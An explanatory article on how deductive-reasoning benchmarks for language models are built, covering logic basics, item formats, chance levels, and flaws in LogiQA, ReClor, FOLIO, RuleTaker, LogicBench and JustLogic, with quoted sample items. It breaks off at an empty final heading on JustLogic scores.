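# Benchmarks of deductive reasoning for instruction-tuned language models: how they are built and what they measure

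## What deduction is and how a benchmark tests it

A deductive reasoning benchmark is a set of test questions for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question comes with a short passage, and the right answer is the one that follows from the passage. Researchers give a model every question and report the share it answers correctly. The questions may come from law school or civil service examinations, from people trained in logic, or from a computer program that generates thousands of them. To interpret the score, a reader needs some logic, to understand why an answer is right, and some knowledge of how the questions are presented to the model.

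### Premises, conclusions and validity

In logic, an argument is a group of statements in which some, called premises, are given as reasons for another, called the conclusion. The premises *entail* the conclusion when it cannot be false while they are all true. An argument with that property is *valid*, and reasoning of this kind is deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* has an everyday example: if a university charges high fees, only rich students will enrol; it does charge high fees; so only rich students will enrol. A reader may reject the first premise, but the argument is still valid because the conclusion has to be true if both premises are.

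An argument can be valid even if all its statements are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion: all popes live in the Vatican, John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. This argument is invalid because the same pattern can lead from true premises to a false conclusion: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. Philosophers call an argument *sound* only if it is valid and its premises are true.

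Deduction benchmarks test validity, not soundness. The model has to take the premises as true, however odd they are, and reason from them alone. In the argument about the pope, a model with facts about John Paul II in its training data could mark the conclusion correct from memory. For this reason, *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly false statements in its generated arguments.

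Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains when letters replace the content words and only words such as "all", "not", "or" and "if" stay in place. Suppose Peter is the son of Greg's mother's brother, and we conclude that Peter is Greg's cousin. Few English speakers would dispute this step, yet many philosophers deny that it is deductively valid, since it depends on what "cousin" means. Anyone who writes test questions has to decide whether to count such steps as valid. Human readers will accept the conclusion, but a theorem prover, which is a program that checks by formal rules whether a conclusion follows from premises, cannot derive it unless somebody adds the meaning of "cousin" as a premise. Han and colleagues (2022) added such premises by hand in *FOLIO*, for instance so that a prover could conclude that a town in a county lies in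 whatever country contains the county.

### Inference forms and fallacies

A few argument forms recur in these tests. Two of them, denying the antecedent and affirming the consequent, are fallacies because they are invalid, though they resemble valid forms.

| Form | Pattern | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If X, then Y. X. So Y. | If Charlie is a dog, he is a mammal. He is a dog. So he is a mammal. | Yes |
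| Modus tollens | If X, then Y. Not Y. So not X. | If Charlie is a dog, he is a mammal. He is not a mammal. So he is not a dog. | Yes |
| Disjunctive syllogism | X or Y. Not X. So Y. | Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn. She does not own a Honda. So she owns a Saturn. | Yes |
| Categorical syllogism | All A are B. No B are C. So no A are C. | All tigers are mammals. No mammals have scales. So no tigers have scales. | Yes, in this pattern |
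| Denying the antecedent | If X, then Y. Not X. So not Y. | If Charlie is a dog, he is a mammal. He is not a dog. So he is not a mammal. | No |
| Affirming the consequent | If X, then Y. Y. So X. | If Charlie is a dog, he is a mammal. He is a mammal. So he is a dog. | No |

A categorical syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories by "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". There are 256 logically distinct types, of which Han and colleagues count only 24 as valid.

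If Charlie is a cat, the premises of both fallacies are true and the conclusions false. OpenStax's introductory philosophy textbook calls such a case a counterexample (*5.4 Types of Inferences*), and a single one proves an argument invalid. Both fallacies treat a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Being a dog is enough to make Charlie a mammal, but he could be a mammal without being a dog. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reprints an admission-test question that tests for this mistake. Its passage claims that if the purpose of laws is to contribute to people's happiness, there is a basis for criticising them, and concludes that if laws have some other purpose, there is no such basis. The correct option describes the flaw, which is denying the antecedent.

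A conclusion reached through a fallacy can still be true, so a benchmark's answer key should not automatically label it "false." If all we know is that dogs are mammals and that Charlie is not a dog, Charlie may or may not be a mammal. The correct answer to a test item that gives those premises and the statement "Charlie is not a mammal" is therefore "unknown."

Examinations often mix deduction with two other kinds of inference. Induction draws a likely conclusion from observed frequencies, as in "most people in Chelsea are rich, John lives in Chelsea, so John is rich." Abduction picks the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. For example, if Tim and Harry had fallen out badly but are now out jogging together, we infer that they have made up. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). A new fact could undo either conclusion, such as Tim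 and Harry still having business to settle, whereas no new premise can undo a valid deduction. In *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues consider deduction especially suitable for numerical scoring because its conclusions are definite.

### Three item formats and their chance levels

Here are four premises: every member of the choir can read music, Ana is a member of the choir, Ben cannot read music, and Cleo can read music. A test writer has three common ways to turn these premises into an item, which is one test question with its recorded answer.

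A multiple-choice item adds a question and several options, only one of them right. With the question "Which of the following must be true?", the options might be:

- A. Cleo is a member of the choir.
- B. Ben is not a member of the choir.
- C. Ana cannot read music.
- D. Everyone who can read music is a member of the choir.

B follows by modus tollens. Of the wrong options, called distractors, A affirms the consequent, C contradicts the premises, and D reverses the first premise. Some LogiQA items instead supply a conclusion, and the model has to find the missing premise. "Dan can read music" does not follow from the four premises, but it would if "Dan is a member of the choir" were added.

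Entailment labelling replaces the options with a single statement, the hypothesis, and a fixed set of labels. "Ben is not a member of the choir" gets the label *entailment*, "Ana cannot read music" gets *contradiction*, and "Cleo is a member of the choir" gets *neutral*, because the premises neither prove it nor rule it out. Real items can be harder. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reprints one about ten new television shows: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazine shows. Seven are still running in January, including all five sitcoms. The hypothesis is that at least one cancelled show was a drama. Three shows were cancelled, none of them a sitcom, and at most two were news-magazine shows, so at least one was a drama and the label is *entailment*.

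This format comes from natural language inference, an older language-processing task with a looser standard. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) point out in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that entailments in the older task also include what "a person would typically infer". "Ana likes singing" might therefore pass as an entailment in that task, but it is neutral by the deductive standard because a choir can have reluctant members.

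In the third format, the model labels the statement true, false or unknown, which closely match the previous labels. Chen and colleagues use "true" when the premises entail the statement, "false" when they entail its negation, and "uncertain" when they entail neither. Some benchmarks offer only "true" and "false", so they need a rule for statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove. Clark and colleagues use the closed-world assumption, under which anything the premises do not prove counts as false. "Cleo is a member of the choir" is therefore unknown on the ordinary, open-world reading and false on the closed-world one. A model that reasons correctly but applies the wrong convention will lose marks.

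The usual score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of items. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy to expect from random guessing. With *k* choices this is 1/*k*:

- multiple choice: 25% with four options, 20% with five;
- entailment labelling: 33.3% with three labels;
- true, false or unknown: 33.3%, rising to 50% where only "true" and "false" are on offer.

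These figures are averages, so a guesser's score on a single test will vary. On a test of 500 four-option items, it would fall between about 21% and 29% nineteen times in twenty. If the items have different numbers of options, the chance score must be weighted by how many items there are of each kind. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents LogiEval, a benchmark whose items have two to six options, most often three, which puts chance at about 29%. An uneven answer key also lets a program score above chance without reading the questions. If half the answers on a three-label test are "true", a program that always prints "true" scores 50%.

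### From trained models to prompted ones

In 2020, testing a model on one of these benchmarks usually meant training it on the benchmark first. For LogiQA, Liu and colleagues set aside 80% of their 8,678 questions for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 10% for the test. One of the models they used was RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model of the time. They turned each question into four strings, each containing the passage, the question and one of the options. The model gave each string a score, and training adjusted the model to favour the right option. On the test questions, the option with the highest score counted as the answer. Clark and colleagues needed only one string and one score for each true-or-false item, and they counted any score above zero as "true".

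Later work uses a model trained this way as a fine-tuned baseline. Such a model cannot produce extra text or answer in the wrong form, and it has also had thousands of labeled examples from which to learn the conventions of one test.

Early language models learned to predict the next piece of text and had no explicit interface for following instructions, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Given the words "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", such a model might continue the pattern with a request for a cake recipe (*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Developers correct this by training the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Some add reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on the model's responses to guide training. The resulting instruction-tuned model responds to requests in ordinary language, including requests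 for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. A reasoning model is an instruction-tuned model trained further to write out a long chain of steps before it answers.

A general model of this kind can be tested on a benchmark without first being trained on its examples. The tester sends the item as a prompt, the model replies in text, and a small program searches the reply for a letter or a label. Liu and colleagues score LogiEval this way. The prompt now has to state the conventions that RoBERTa could learn from examples. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) uses a prompt for FOLIO items that defines all three labels, forbids outside knowledge, and includes an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions. This last instruction departs from standard logic. Contradictory premises can never all be true,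 so by the definition of entailment they entail every statement.

A *zero-shot* prompt contains only instructions and the new item. A *few-shot* prompt also contains some solved items, without changing the model itself. The one-shot prompt for FOLIO in *LINC* (2023) gives six premises about paper, woodware and a worksheet, the conclusion "A worksheet is not dispensable" and its answer, "Uncertain", before the item to solve. In *GLoRE*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) drew one, two or five solved items at random from each of their test sets. The distinction between zero-shot and few-shot is not always clear. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) has one prompt with a syllogism in logical notation and the grammar of that notation, and another that adds the type of syllogism and an example of that type.

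"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so a model tested zero-shot may already have been trained on many examples in the same format. Flan V2, a collection that developers use for instruction tuning, holds over a million question-answer pairs from existing language-processing sources, according to *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025).

### Construct validity

Whether a high score shows skill at deduction is a question of *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing that is unrelated to the validity of arguments. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test targets. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. For LogiQA, the phenomenon is deductive reasoning, the task is to read an exam passage and choose one of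 four options, and the metric is accuracy.

A benchmark score may depend on things other than deduction. A model can lose marks because its reply does not fit a strict answer format, or gain them because it already knew the answer. The task may also test too little of deduction. Han and colleagues object that ProntoQA, a generated benchmark, contains only questions that repeated modus ponens can solve, so a perfect score would not show whether a model can manage a disjunctive syllogism. One remedy is to make a narrower claim, as Chen and colleagues do by limiting theirs to propositional logic, the logic of words such as "if", "or" and "not", which excludes reasoning with "all" and "some".

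### The main benchmarks in order

Three of the benchmarks date from 2020. Clark and colleagues released RuleTaker, whose true-or-false items come from a program that combines random facts and rules. Yu and colleagues built ReClor from four-option questions in graduate admission tests, and Liu and colleagues built LogiQA from four-option questions in the Chinese civil service examination. FOLIO followed in 2022. Its stories are written in both English and first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some", so that a theorem prover could check the labels. GLoRE put existing test sets into a common format for instruction-tuned models in 2023.

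JustLogic, which appeared in January 2025, uses generated items labelled true, false or uncertain, while LogiEval, which appeared in May 2025, uses questions from a range of human examinations. *LogiCoT* (2023) uses the name LogiEval for an earlier suite of eight datasets, so a "LogiEval" score from 2023 refers to that suite.

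## Taking questions from human examinations

A quick way to get several thousand logic questions is to take them from existing human examinations. LogiQA, LogiQA 2.0, ReClor and AR-LSAT all began this way. Yu and colleagues chose examination questions for ReClor because they doubted that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, could write questions as hard. Liu and colleagues similarly chose examination papers for LogiQA because experts had written them, while crowdworkers had labelled most earlier reading tests.

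### How LogiQA's filters shaped its coverage

Liu and colleagues collected 13,918 questions, each with its passage, options and correct answer, from the official website of China's National Civil Servants Examination. They kept 8,678 after cleaning, which removed about 38% of the questions. Their paper does not give the number removed by each filter.

They began by dropping every question that did not have exactly four options. As a result, a random guess is equally likely to be right on every question, and one program can score the whole set. The filter reduces coverage very little unless the examiners tested some kind of reasoning only in other formats.

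Next they dropped questions with images or tables. A LogiQA score is therefore evidence only about deduction from prose, not from a diagram, seating plan or timetable. They also removed any question containing the keywords "underlined" or "sort sentences", since plain text loses the underlining and a program has trouble with the numbered sentences. Putting sentences in order is not deduction, so losing those questions arguably makes the test purer. But the keyword filter would also remove a sound logic puzzle that happened to mention an underlined word.

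The paper's introduction also mentions a filter against questions heavy in mathematics, but the paper's list of steps doesn't include it. Some counting remains, as in a question about who can join a team of four chosen from three women and five men, under rules about who may serve with whom.

The last step removed repeated pairs of passage and question, which would otherwise count twice or appear in both the training and test sets. Different questions about the same passage could still remain, as could reworded copies.

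None of these filters checks whether the answer follows from the passage, though in many items it does. In one item, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none. The correct option is that he did not drive. It follows by modus tollens (he did not visit his teacher), disjunctive syllogism (so he went to the gym) and modus tollens again (so he did not drive), with no outside knowledge.

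Another item requires judgement as well as deduction. It defines children's products as products intended for play or use by children of 12 or younger, and asks which of four things qualifies. Comic books for ten-year-olds fit best. But to reject brightly wrapped lollipops and the bumper cars that children love at an amusement park, the test-taker must decide what counts as "use" and who the cars are intended for.

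Liu and colleagues split their questions 80/10/10 at random, which left 867 for testing. The files they released are split differently, with 7,376 training questions and 651 each for validation and testing, according to the description published with the data. That is roughly 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks on current models, uses the 651-question test set. A score from the 2020 paper and one from a tool like EvalScope may therefore be based on different questions, so a gap of two or three points means little.

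A random split also puts questions from the same examiners in both the training and test sets, so a fine-tuned baseline can score higher on the test by using examiners' habits it learned in training.

### What translation does to a logic question

LogiQA's questions were in Chinese, and most published scores are for an English translation. A loose translation can do more harm to a logic question than to ordinary prose, because the answer can depend on a single small word.

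One LogiQA item is about six football players, U, V, W, X, Y and Z. Exactly one of V and X is on the field. V is off the field only if U is off. If W is on, X is on, and if Y and Z are both on, W is on. The task is to pick the suitable arrangement when U and Z are on. Because U is on, V must be on, so X is off. W must then be off too, so Y and Z cannot both be on. Z is on, so Y is off, and the right option has V on and Y off.

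Suppose a translator had written "if" instead of "only if", so that V is off the field *if* U is off. With U on the field, that rule doesn't restrict V, and three of the four options become possible. The English would read just as smoothly, and the answer key would still list one right answer.

Accounts conflict on how the first version of LogiQA was translated into English. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that five professional English speakers translated it by hand and that three proofreaders sent back anything they rejected. The later paper on LogiQA 2.0 describes the same text as machine translation with human editing. Both accounts could be loosely true if the five people worked from machine drafts. The LogiQA 2.0 team had some reason to criticize the old version, but several of them had worked on it, and the admission reflects badly on them. So it seems safest to treat the English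 of version 1 as edited machine translation.

The 2020 scores are little help in judging how much translation damaged the questions. RoBERTa got 35.31% on the English test and its Chinese counterpart got 37.33% on the Chinese one. BERT, a similar model, got 32.08% and 34.77%. Both did better in Chinese, the original language, but the gaps are small for a test of this size, and the English and Chinese models had different training. The scores are also too close to chance to show much of the damage, since a model that is mostly guessing loses very little when a question stops making sense. Translation errors matter more now than they did in 2020, because a model that solves nearly everything would lose marks on every garbled question.

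### LogiQA 2.0

The second version started with 16,490 questions, and 15,937 remained after cleaning. Cleaning removed about 3% of the questions, compared with 38% for the first version, so someone had probably already sorted the material before the questions were counted. The English edition has 15,708 questions because the team left out those that depend on Chinese language or culture.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Logiqa2.0 dataset* that they added newly released examination papers, which about 20 provinces produce each year, and practice questions from "various sources". They hired Speechocean, a data annotation company, to translate everything again, and told it to keep the logic of each original question and make every pronoun unambiguous. Three workers then answered each translated question, and if two or more of them disagreed with the recorded answer, the translators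 had to redo the translation. This check would probably catch a slip like the one in the football example, because people working from the English would no longer agree on one option.

The same document reports that the work ran from 20 October to 3 December 2021, took 667 hours and cost 45,000 yuan. That is about two and a half minutes and three yuan for each of the 15,708 questions. A question in version 1 averages about 150 words and punctuation marks, including the passage and all four options. Typing that much takes about two and a half minutes, and the three workers also had to solve the question. Either the 667 hours cover only part of the job, or the translators were correcting existing drafts.

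A published sample of LogiQA 2.0 contains mistakes that suggest the translations were drafted by machine. In an item about contaminated drinking water, some of the options call the passage's reasoning "the dry argument". The Chinese term for the stem of an examination question contains a character that can also mean "dry". In another item, a suggestion about where to eat ends with the stray word "Bar". This is apparently a translation of a Chinese particle that softens suggestions, which is written with the same character as "bar". A professional translator working from scratch would be unlikely to make either mistake, though neither affects the logic of the questions.

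A third translation error in the sample does lose a negation. The item defines the frustration of people who see the truth while the crowd ignores them, and asks which of four lines of verse expresses it. One option reads "Drunkenly lying on the battlefield jun Mo smile". The untranslated words "jun mo" mean roughly "sir, do not", and the original line, from a well-known Tang dynasty poem, asks the listener not to laugh at a drunken soldier. The error doesn't change the answer, because this option is wrong either way. But the item tests knowledge of classical Chinese poetry, and it remained in the dataset after the removal of culture-bound questions.

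### Turning options into entailment pairs

LogiQA 2.0 also contains 39,414 entailment pairs, which the team used rules to make from the multiple-choice questions, following earlier work on converting question-answering datasets. In outline, the passage becomes the premises and an option becomes the hypothesis. The pair gets the label *entailed* if the option is right and *not entailed* if it is wrong.

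In the example about Mark, "Mark didn't drive last night" would become an entailed hypothesis. "Mark visited his teacher", which the premises contradict, and "Mark went to the gym with his teacher", which they leave open, would both be labeled not entailed. With only two labels, the converted task can't show whether a model can distinguish a statement that must be false from one that might be true.

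The labels are also likely to be uneven. Converting all four options of a question yields one entailed pair and three that are not, so always answering "not entailed" would score 75%. The 39,414 pairs average about two and a half per English question, so the team did not convert every option of every question, and finding the actual balance requires counting the labels in the files. Anyone quoting a score on these pairs should also give the share of the most common label.

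A more serious difficulty is that the rule works only for questions that ask what follows from the passage. One LogiQA 2.0 question describes an argument that medieval Arab poets took no interest in Aristotle's theory of poetry, because anyone interested in it would want to read Homer, and nobody translated Homer into Arabic until modern times. It asks which option supports the argument. The correct option is that some Arab translators had Greek manuscripts of Homer, so they could have translated him had anyone wanted it. The passage does not entail this option, so labelling the pair *entailed* would be a mistake. For questions like this, the option must be added to the premises and the argument's conclusion used as the hypothesis. Even then, the option may only make the conclusion more plausible, not certain.

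The example pair that Liu and colleagues print for LogiQA 2.0 shows that a necessary condition can also go missing. In the premise, a software company has three Cantonese employees, one from Beijing and three northerners. Four people only develop software and two only sell products. The hypothesis is that there may be at least 7 people and at most 12, and the label is *not entailed*. Because Beijing is in the north, the employee from Beijing can be one of the three northerners, so the smallest possible number is 6, not 7. The largest is 12, if the six people listed by origin are all different from the six listed by job. But that maximum holds only if the lists cover the whole staff, and the pair does not include that condition. The label is still right, but a model could reach it because the company might have more than 12 employees, rather than because the minimum is 6, as the examiner intended.

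### ReClor and AR-LSAT

ReClor's 6,138 questions were originally written in English and come from websites and books. About 91% are from actual past exams of the GMAT, used for business school admissions, and the LSAT, used for law school admissions. The rest are from practice exams. Yu and colleagues split the questions into 4,638 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The examination questions used in ReClor originally had five options. To stay within fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows limited copying, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question. This raised the chance level from 20% to 25%. If the examiners designed one of the four wrong options to mislead most people, random deletion also removes it from a quarter of the questions. ReClor is therefore probably a little easier than the examinations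 it came from, and accuracy on it can't be read as an LSAT or GMAT result.

*ReClor* tests more than deduction. Yu and colleagues sorted its test questions into 17 types, and only 4.6% ask for something that follows logically from the premises. Another 3% ask for an assumption that would make the argument valid, which is also a deductive task. Far more ask the reader to weaken an argument (11.3%), strengthen it (9.4%) or explain a puzzling situation (8.4%). In one question of the last type, drivers who always use headlights have fewer collisions, yet laws that make everyone use them don't reduce collisions. The right option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to. This explains both facts well but doesn't follow from them, so the question tests abduction rather than deduction.

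*AR-LSAT* (2021) uses a different part of the law school test, the analytical reasoning questions known to candidates as logic games. It has 2,046 questions from nearly 90 tests given between 1991 and 2016, and it keeps all five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. Each game gives some participants and some rules, and the solver has to order the participants, sort them into groups or assign them to positions.

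In one example from *AR-LSAT*, seven people, A to G, each serve on one of two committees, X or Y. If C serves on X, then D and E serve on Y. F and G serve on different committees, as do A and E. If G serves on X, so does B. An option breaks a rule if it puts C and D together on X, or A and E together on Y. The rules can also be combined. If C serves on X, then E serves on Y, so A must serve on X.

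These games come much closer to pure deduction than anything in ReClor. They list all the participants and positions and state the rules explicitly, and the answers don't depend on what real committees are like. Seven people can be assigned to two committees in only 128 ways, so a short program could check them all to confirm the answer, once someone had written the rules in code. But the games test a narrow range of reasoning. A model could become very good at arranging people under constraints and remain poor at spotting a conclusion buried in an ordinary paragraph.

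### The North Tarrytown question

The published sample of LogiQA 2.0 includes a question that would be unusual in the Chinese civil service examination. It concerns the town council of North Tarrytown, which wants to rename the town Sleepy Hollow. The council expects the link with the writer Washington Irving to increase tourism and bring the inhabitants immediate financial benefits. The question asks what this argument assumes.

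It is a GMAT question. A user called Bunuel posted it on GMAT Club, a forum for business school applicants, where a tutor replied that it came from an official volume of verbal questions for 2020. The forum version has five options, A to E, and the answer is E. The LogiQA 2.0 version omits option A and lists the other four in reverse order (E, D, C, B).

Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option from every question in ReClor and reordered the rest. The LogiQA 2.0 text also has a stray space after the apostrophe in "the town' s association", as does a ReClor question about arthritis, in "the body' s immune system". So the question may have come from ReClor, or from a website that both teams copied. It could also have come from KMF, a Chinese test-preparation site that has the question in English and credits the same year's official guide. "Practice questions from various sources" could easily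 include a site like that. Finding the identical question in ReClor's files would settle the overlap, but the evidence here does not include such a match.

It is probably not the only one. Of the first 24 questions in the sample, nine read like American admission questions, on subjects such as radio collars for rhinoceroses, the cost of scholarly journals and the certification of plumbers. All nine have identification numbers above 10,800, which suggests that they were added as a batch. Twenty-four questions are too few to estimate the share in the whole dataset. Still, "Chinese civil service questions" is an incomplete description of LogiQA 2.0. Anyone who reports results on both LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor should check for shared questions before treating them as independent tests, because a model trained on one may have seen part of the other.

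### The case for expert-written questions

The North Tarrytown question also shows the kind of question professional examiners write. The right answer is that changing the name would immediately cost less per inhabitant than it would bring in. Tutors on the forum check this by supposing it false. If the cost were at least as high as the revenue, the inhabitants would get no immediate benefit and the council's conclusion would fail. The conclusion can't be true without the assumption, so the question is about entailment even though it doesn't ask what follows from the passage.

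Each distractor is wrong for a different reason. One states that other towns changed their names and gained tourists. This would encourage the council but isn't required, since North Tarrytown could succeed where nobody had tried before. Another states that the town can improve its tourist facilities very cheaply. This isn't required either, because even an expensive improvement would pay for itself if the revenue were higher still, but it sounds like the right answer. A reader who picks whatever sounds favourable to the council could choose any of several wrong answers. It would be hard to get distractors this good from a crowdworker or a template-filling program.

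The examiners' answer key gives a letter for each question but no proof, so a benchmark builder who copies the key has to trust it. Sometimes the recorded answer is wrong. Another question in the LogiQA 2.0 sample has these premises: if peace in Asia and Africa is guaranteed, world peace is guaranteed; world peace can be guaranteed only when terrorism is completely eradicated; and terrorism continues. It follows that world peace is not guaranteed, and so peace in Asia and peace in Africa are not both guaranteed. The recorded answer is that peace in Asia is not guaranteed, which doesn't follow, because peace might be lacking only in Africa. Another option does follow: if peace in Asia is guaranteed, then peace in Africa is not. A model that reasons correctly will therefore be marked wrong. The error could be the examiner's, or it could have arisen during copying or translation, and without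 a written proof there is no quick way to tell.

Exam questions are also not always deductive. Civil service and admission tests select people for jobs and courses that need judgement as well as logic, and the LogiQA 2.0 sample includes questions that only require choosing the best paraphrase of a passage or identifying its main point. Anyone building a test of deduction from these exams has to pick out the deductive questions individually. Doing so might leave fewer than a hundred items in ReClor's test set, but it would remove far fewer items from AR-LSAT than from ReClor.

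Benchmarks built from past examinations also lack the secrecy of a live one, because the questions often become public soon after people sit them. The Chinese papers go online after each sitting. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, releases some of its papers, such as the scored sections from April 2025 in LSAC's *Law School Admission Test* (2025), though it forbids readers to pass them on. Forum members then post the questions with full explanations of every option, as they did for the North Tarrytown question. A language model's training data may therefore include both the answer and several tutors' reasons for it.

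## Writing or generating questions whose answers can be proved

Benchmark builders can express each question in a formal language as well as in English. A program can then compute the answer, so the builders do not have to rely on an examiner's unproved answer key.

The program determines the label with two tests, as Ni, Xiao and Liang explain in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026). It first adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If these statements cannot all be true together, the premises entail the conclusion and the label is "true". The program then replaces the negation with the conclusion itself, and if this produces a contradiction, the label is "false". If neither test produces a contradiction, the label is "unknown". The program must also check that the premises are consistent, because contradictory premises would make every conclusion both true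 and false.

### FOLIO: stories paired with formulas

For FOLIO, Schoelkopf, Han and colleagues recruited students and researchers who had studied first-order logic. The recruits wrote 487 stories, each a set of premises, with about 1,430 conclusions.

For 304 of the stories, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages to find a topic and wrote everything from scratch. One story says that there are six types of wild turkey, that Tom is a wild turkey, and that he does not belong to any of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, because that is the only type left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. The writers also wrote every sentence as a formula. The one about the six types begins ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → EasternWildTurkey(x) ∨ …), which means that for every x, if x is a wild turkey, then x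 is an Eastern wild turkey or one of the other five types.

For the other 183 stories, a program linked valid syllogisms, written with letters, so that the conclusion of one became a premise of the next. Writers then replaced the letters with real categories. In one of these stories, employees who are good at time management are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, and those who perform better have more chances of promotion. James does not have more chances of promotion, so it follows by three uses of modus tollens that he is not good at time management.

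In ordinary English, "or" sometimes allows both alternatives and sometimes doesn't, so the team reserved "either … or" for cases where only one alternative can be true. Reviewers also found factual errors or biased content in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote them. They narrowed some sweeping claims, for example by limiting one to all the science fiction "that Dan knows".

Finally, a theorem prover from a Stanford course checked that the formulas were well formed and produced the recorded labels. The whole project took 980 hours, or about 40 minutes per conclusion. The prover processes only the formulas, so it cannot detect an English sentence whose meaning differs slightly from its formula. Ni and colleagues later found possible label errors in 3.8% of the training items and 1.5% of the validation items.

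### RuleTaker and ProofWriter: facts, rules and proof depth

Clark and colleagues built RuleTaker in the opposite order, with a program that creates the logic first and the English last. It randomly generates up to 16 facts and up to nine rules about a few people or animals. The facts might include "Bob is big", and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The program applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the results to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. This gives it a complete list of what follows, with proofs, from which it can choose questions.

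Proving "Bob is green" takes two steps, one from big to rough and one from rough to green. The *depth* of a proof is the number of successive rule applications in it, and a statement with several proofs takes the depth of the shallowest one. A statement that appears among the facts has depth 0. RuleTaker's questions go up to depth 5, with equal numbers of true and false answers.

Grading questions by depth lets researchers train a model on shallow questions and test it on deeper ones. RoBERTa, trained only at depth 0, scored 100% on new questions of that depth but 11% at depth 5, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had probably learned to treat a statement as false unless the text stated it. That works for looking up facts, but it gives the wrong answer for almost any statement that needs a proof. When the training questions went up to depth 3, RoBERTa scored 97.6% at depth 5.

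*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extended these datasets with a version that includes the label "unknown". It also supplied every possible proof for each provable answer, so a tester can mark a model's steps as well. A bug in the generator had let through a few sets of rules under which a statement could be true on one valid reading and false on another. The team corrected the program and generated new data, whereas mistakes in an examination key have to be found and fixed one at a time.

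RuleTaker's basic English uses only 101 different words. To make it more varied, crowdworkers rephrased the facts and rules behind 40,000 questions, but some of them weakened the statements. One worker turned the facts that Alan is round, blue and kind into "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". Someone who tends to be blue may not be blue now, so a strict reader could fairly answer "unknown" where the answer key has "true".

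### LogicBench: one inference rule at a time

*LogicBench* (2024) groups its items by inference rule instead of depth. It covers 25 rules, with 20 passages for each. Every item needs only one rule, so a low score on a group points to a weakness with that rule. For a modus tollens item, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences "Liam finished his work early" and "he will order pizza for dinner". A template joined them into premises, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the premises as a short story in which Liam plans to order pizza if he finishes early, but decides not to order it. The question is whether it follows that he did not finish early.

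The benchmark's creators reviewed the stories themselves because no prover could check the rewritten English. Some wrong options can be rejected without any logic, such as the two in Liam's item about Sarah and Rebecca, who are not in the story. In the yes-or-no version, 1,000 of the 1,520 answers are "no", so always answering "no" scores 66%.

Eight of the 25 patterns are not strictly deductive. In one, heavy blocks are normally on the table and block B is heavy, so the expected conclusion is that B is on the table, but a new fact could overturn it. The scores for individual rules are therefore more useful than the total. On multiple-choice questions, for example, GPT-4 got every modus ponens item right but only 87% of the modus tollens items.

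### JustLogic: one item from start to finish

JustLogic combines longer proofs with several argument forms. The program of Chen and colleagues starts from a conclusion and works backwards, choosing among seven forms. This is how it could build an item of depth three:

1. **Choose a conclusion and a form.** The conclusion is "not R", and the form is disjunctive syllogism: P or not R; not P; so not R.
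2. **Support a premise.** "Not P" now needs its own argument, such as modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; so not P.
3. **Repeat.** "Not Q" gets a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects an assumption because it leads to a contradiction: if Q then S; if Q then not S; so not Q.
4. **Insert sentences.** Let P be "glaciers are made of ice", Q "violins have strings", R "bees make honey" and S "owls hunt at night".

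The model sees only the four premises that have no argument of their own:

- It is a fact that either glaciers are made of ice or bees do not make honey.
- Once we know that glaciers are made of ice, we also know that violins have strings.
- If violins have strings, then owls hunt at night.
- Assuming violins have strings, we know that owls do not hunt at night.

The program might then ask about "Bees make honey", the negation of the conclusion. Four sentences can be true or false in 16 combinations, and only two of these make all the premises true. Those two differ only in whether owls hunt at night. In both, glaciers are not made of ice, violins have no strings and bees do not make honey, so the label is "false". A model that answers from memory will get it wrong. For an "uncertain" item, the program would instead ask about an unused sentence on the same topic, such as "Bees live in hives".

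The real program draws its sentences from a database of about a million and has 8 to 16 ways to word each logical form. It grades items by *proof size*, the total number of argument forms in the proof. In this example, both size and depth are three. If a separate argument supported each premise of the disjunctive syllogism, the size would still be three but the depth would be only two. Of the 1,000 items with proof size seven, the largest size, only 21 need seven steps in a row.

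### How models score on JustLogic

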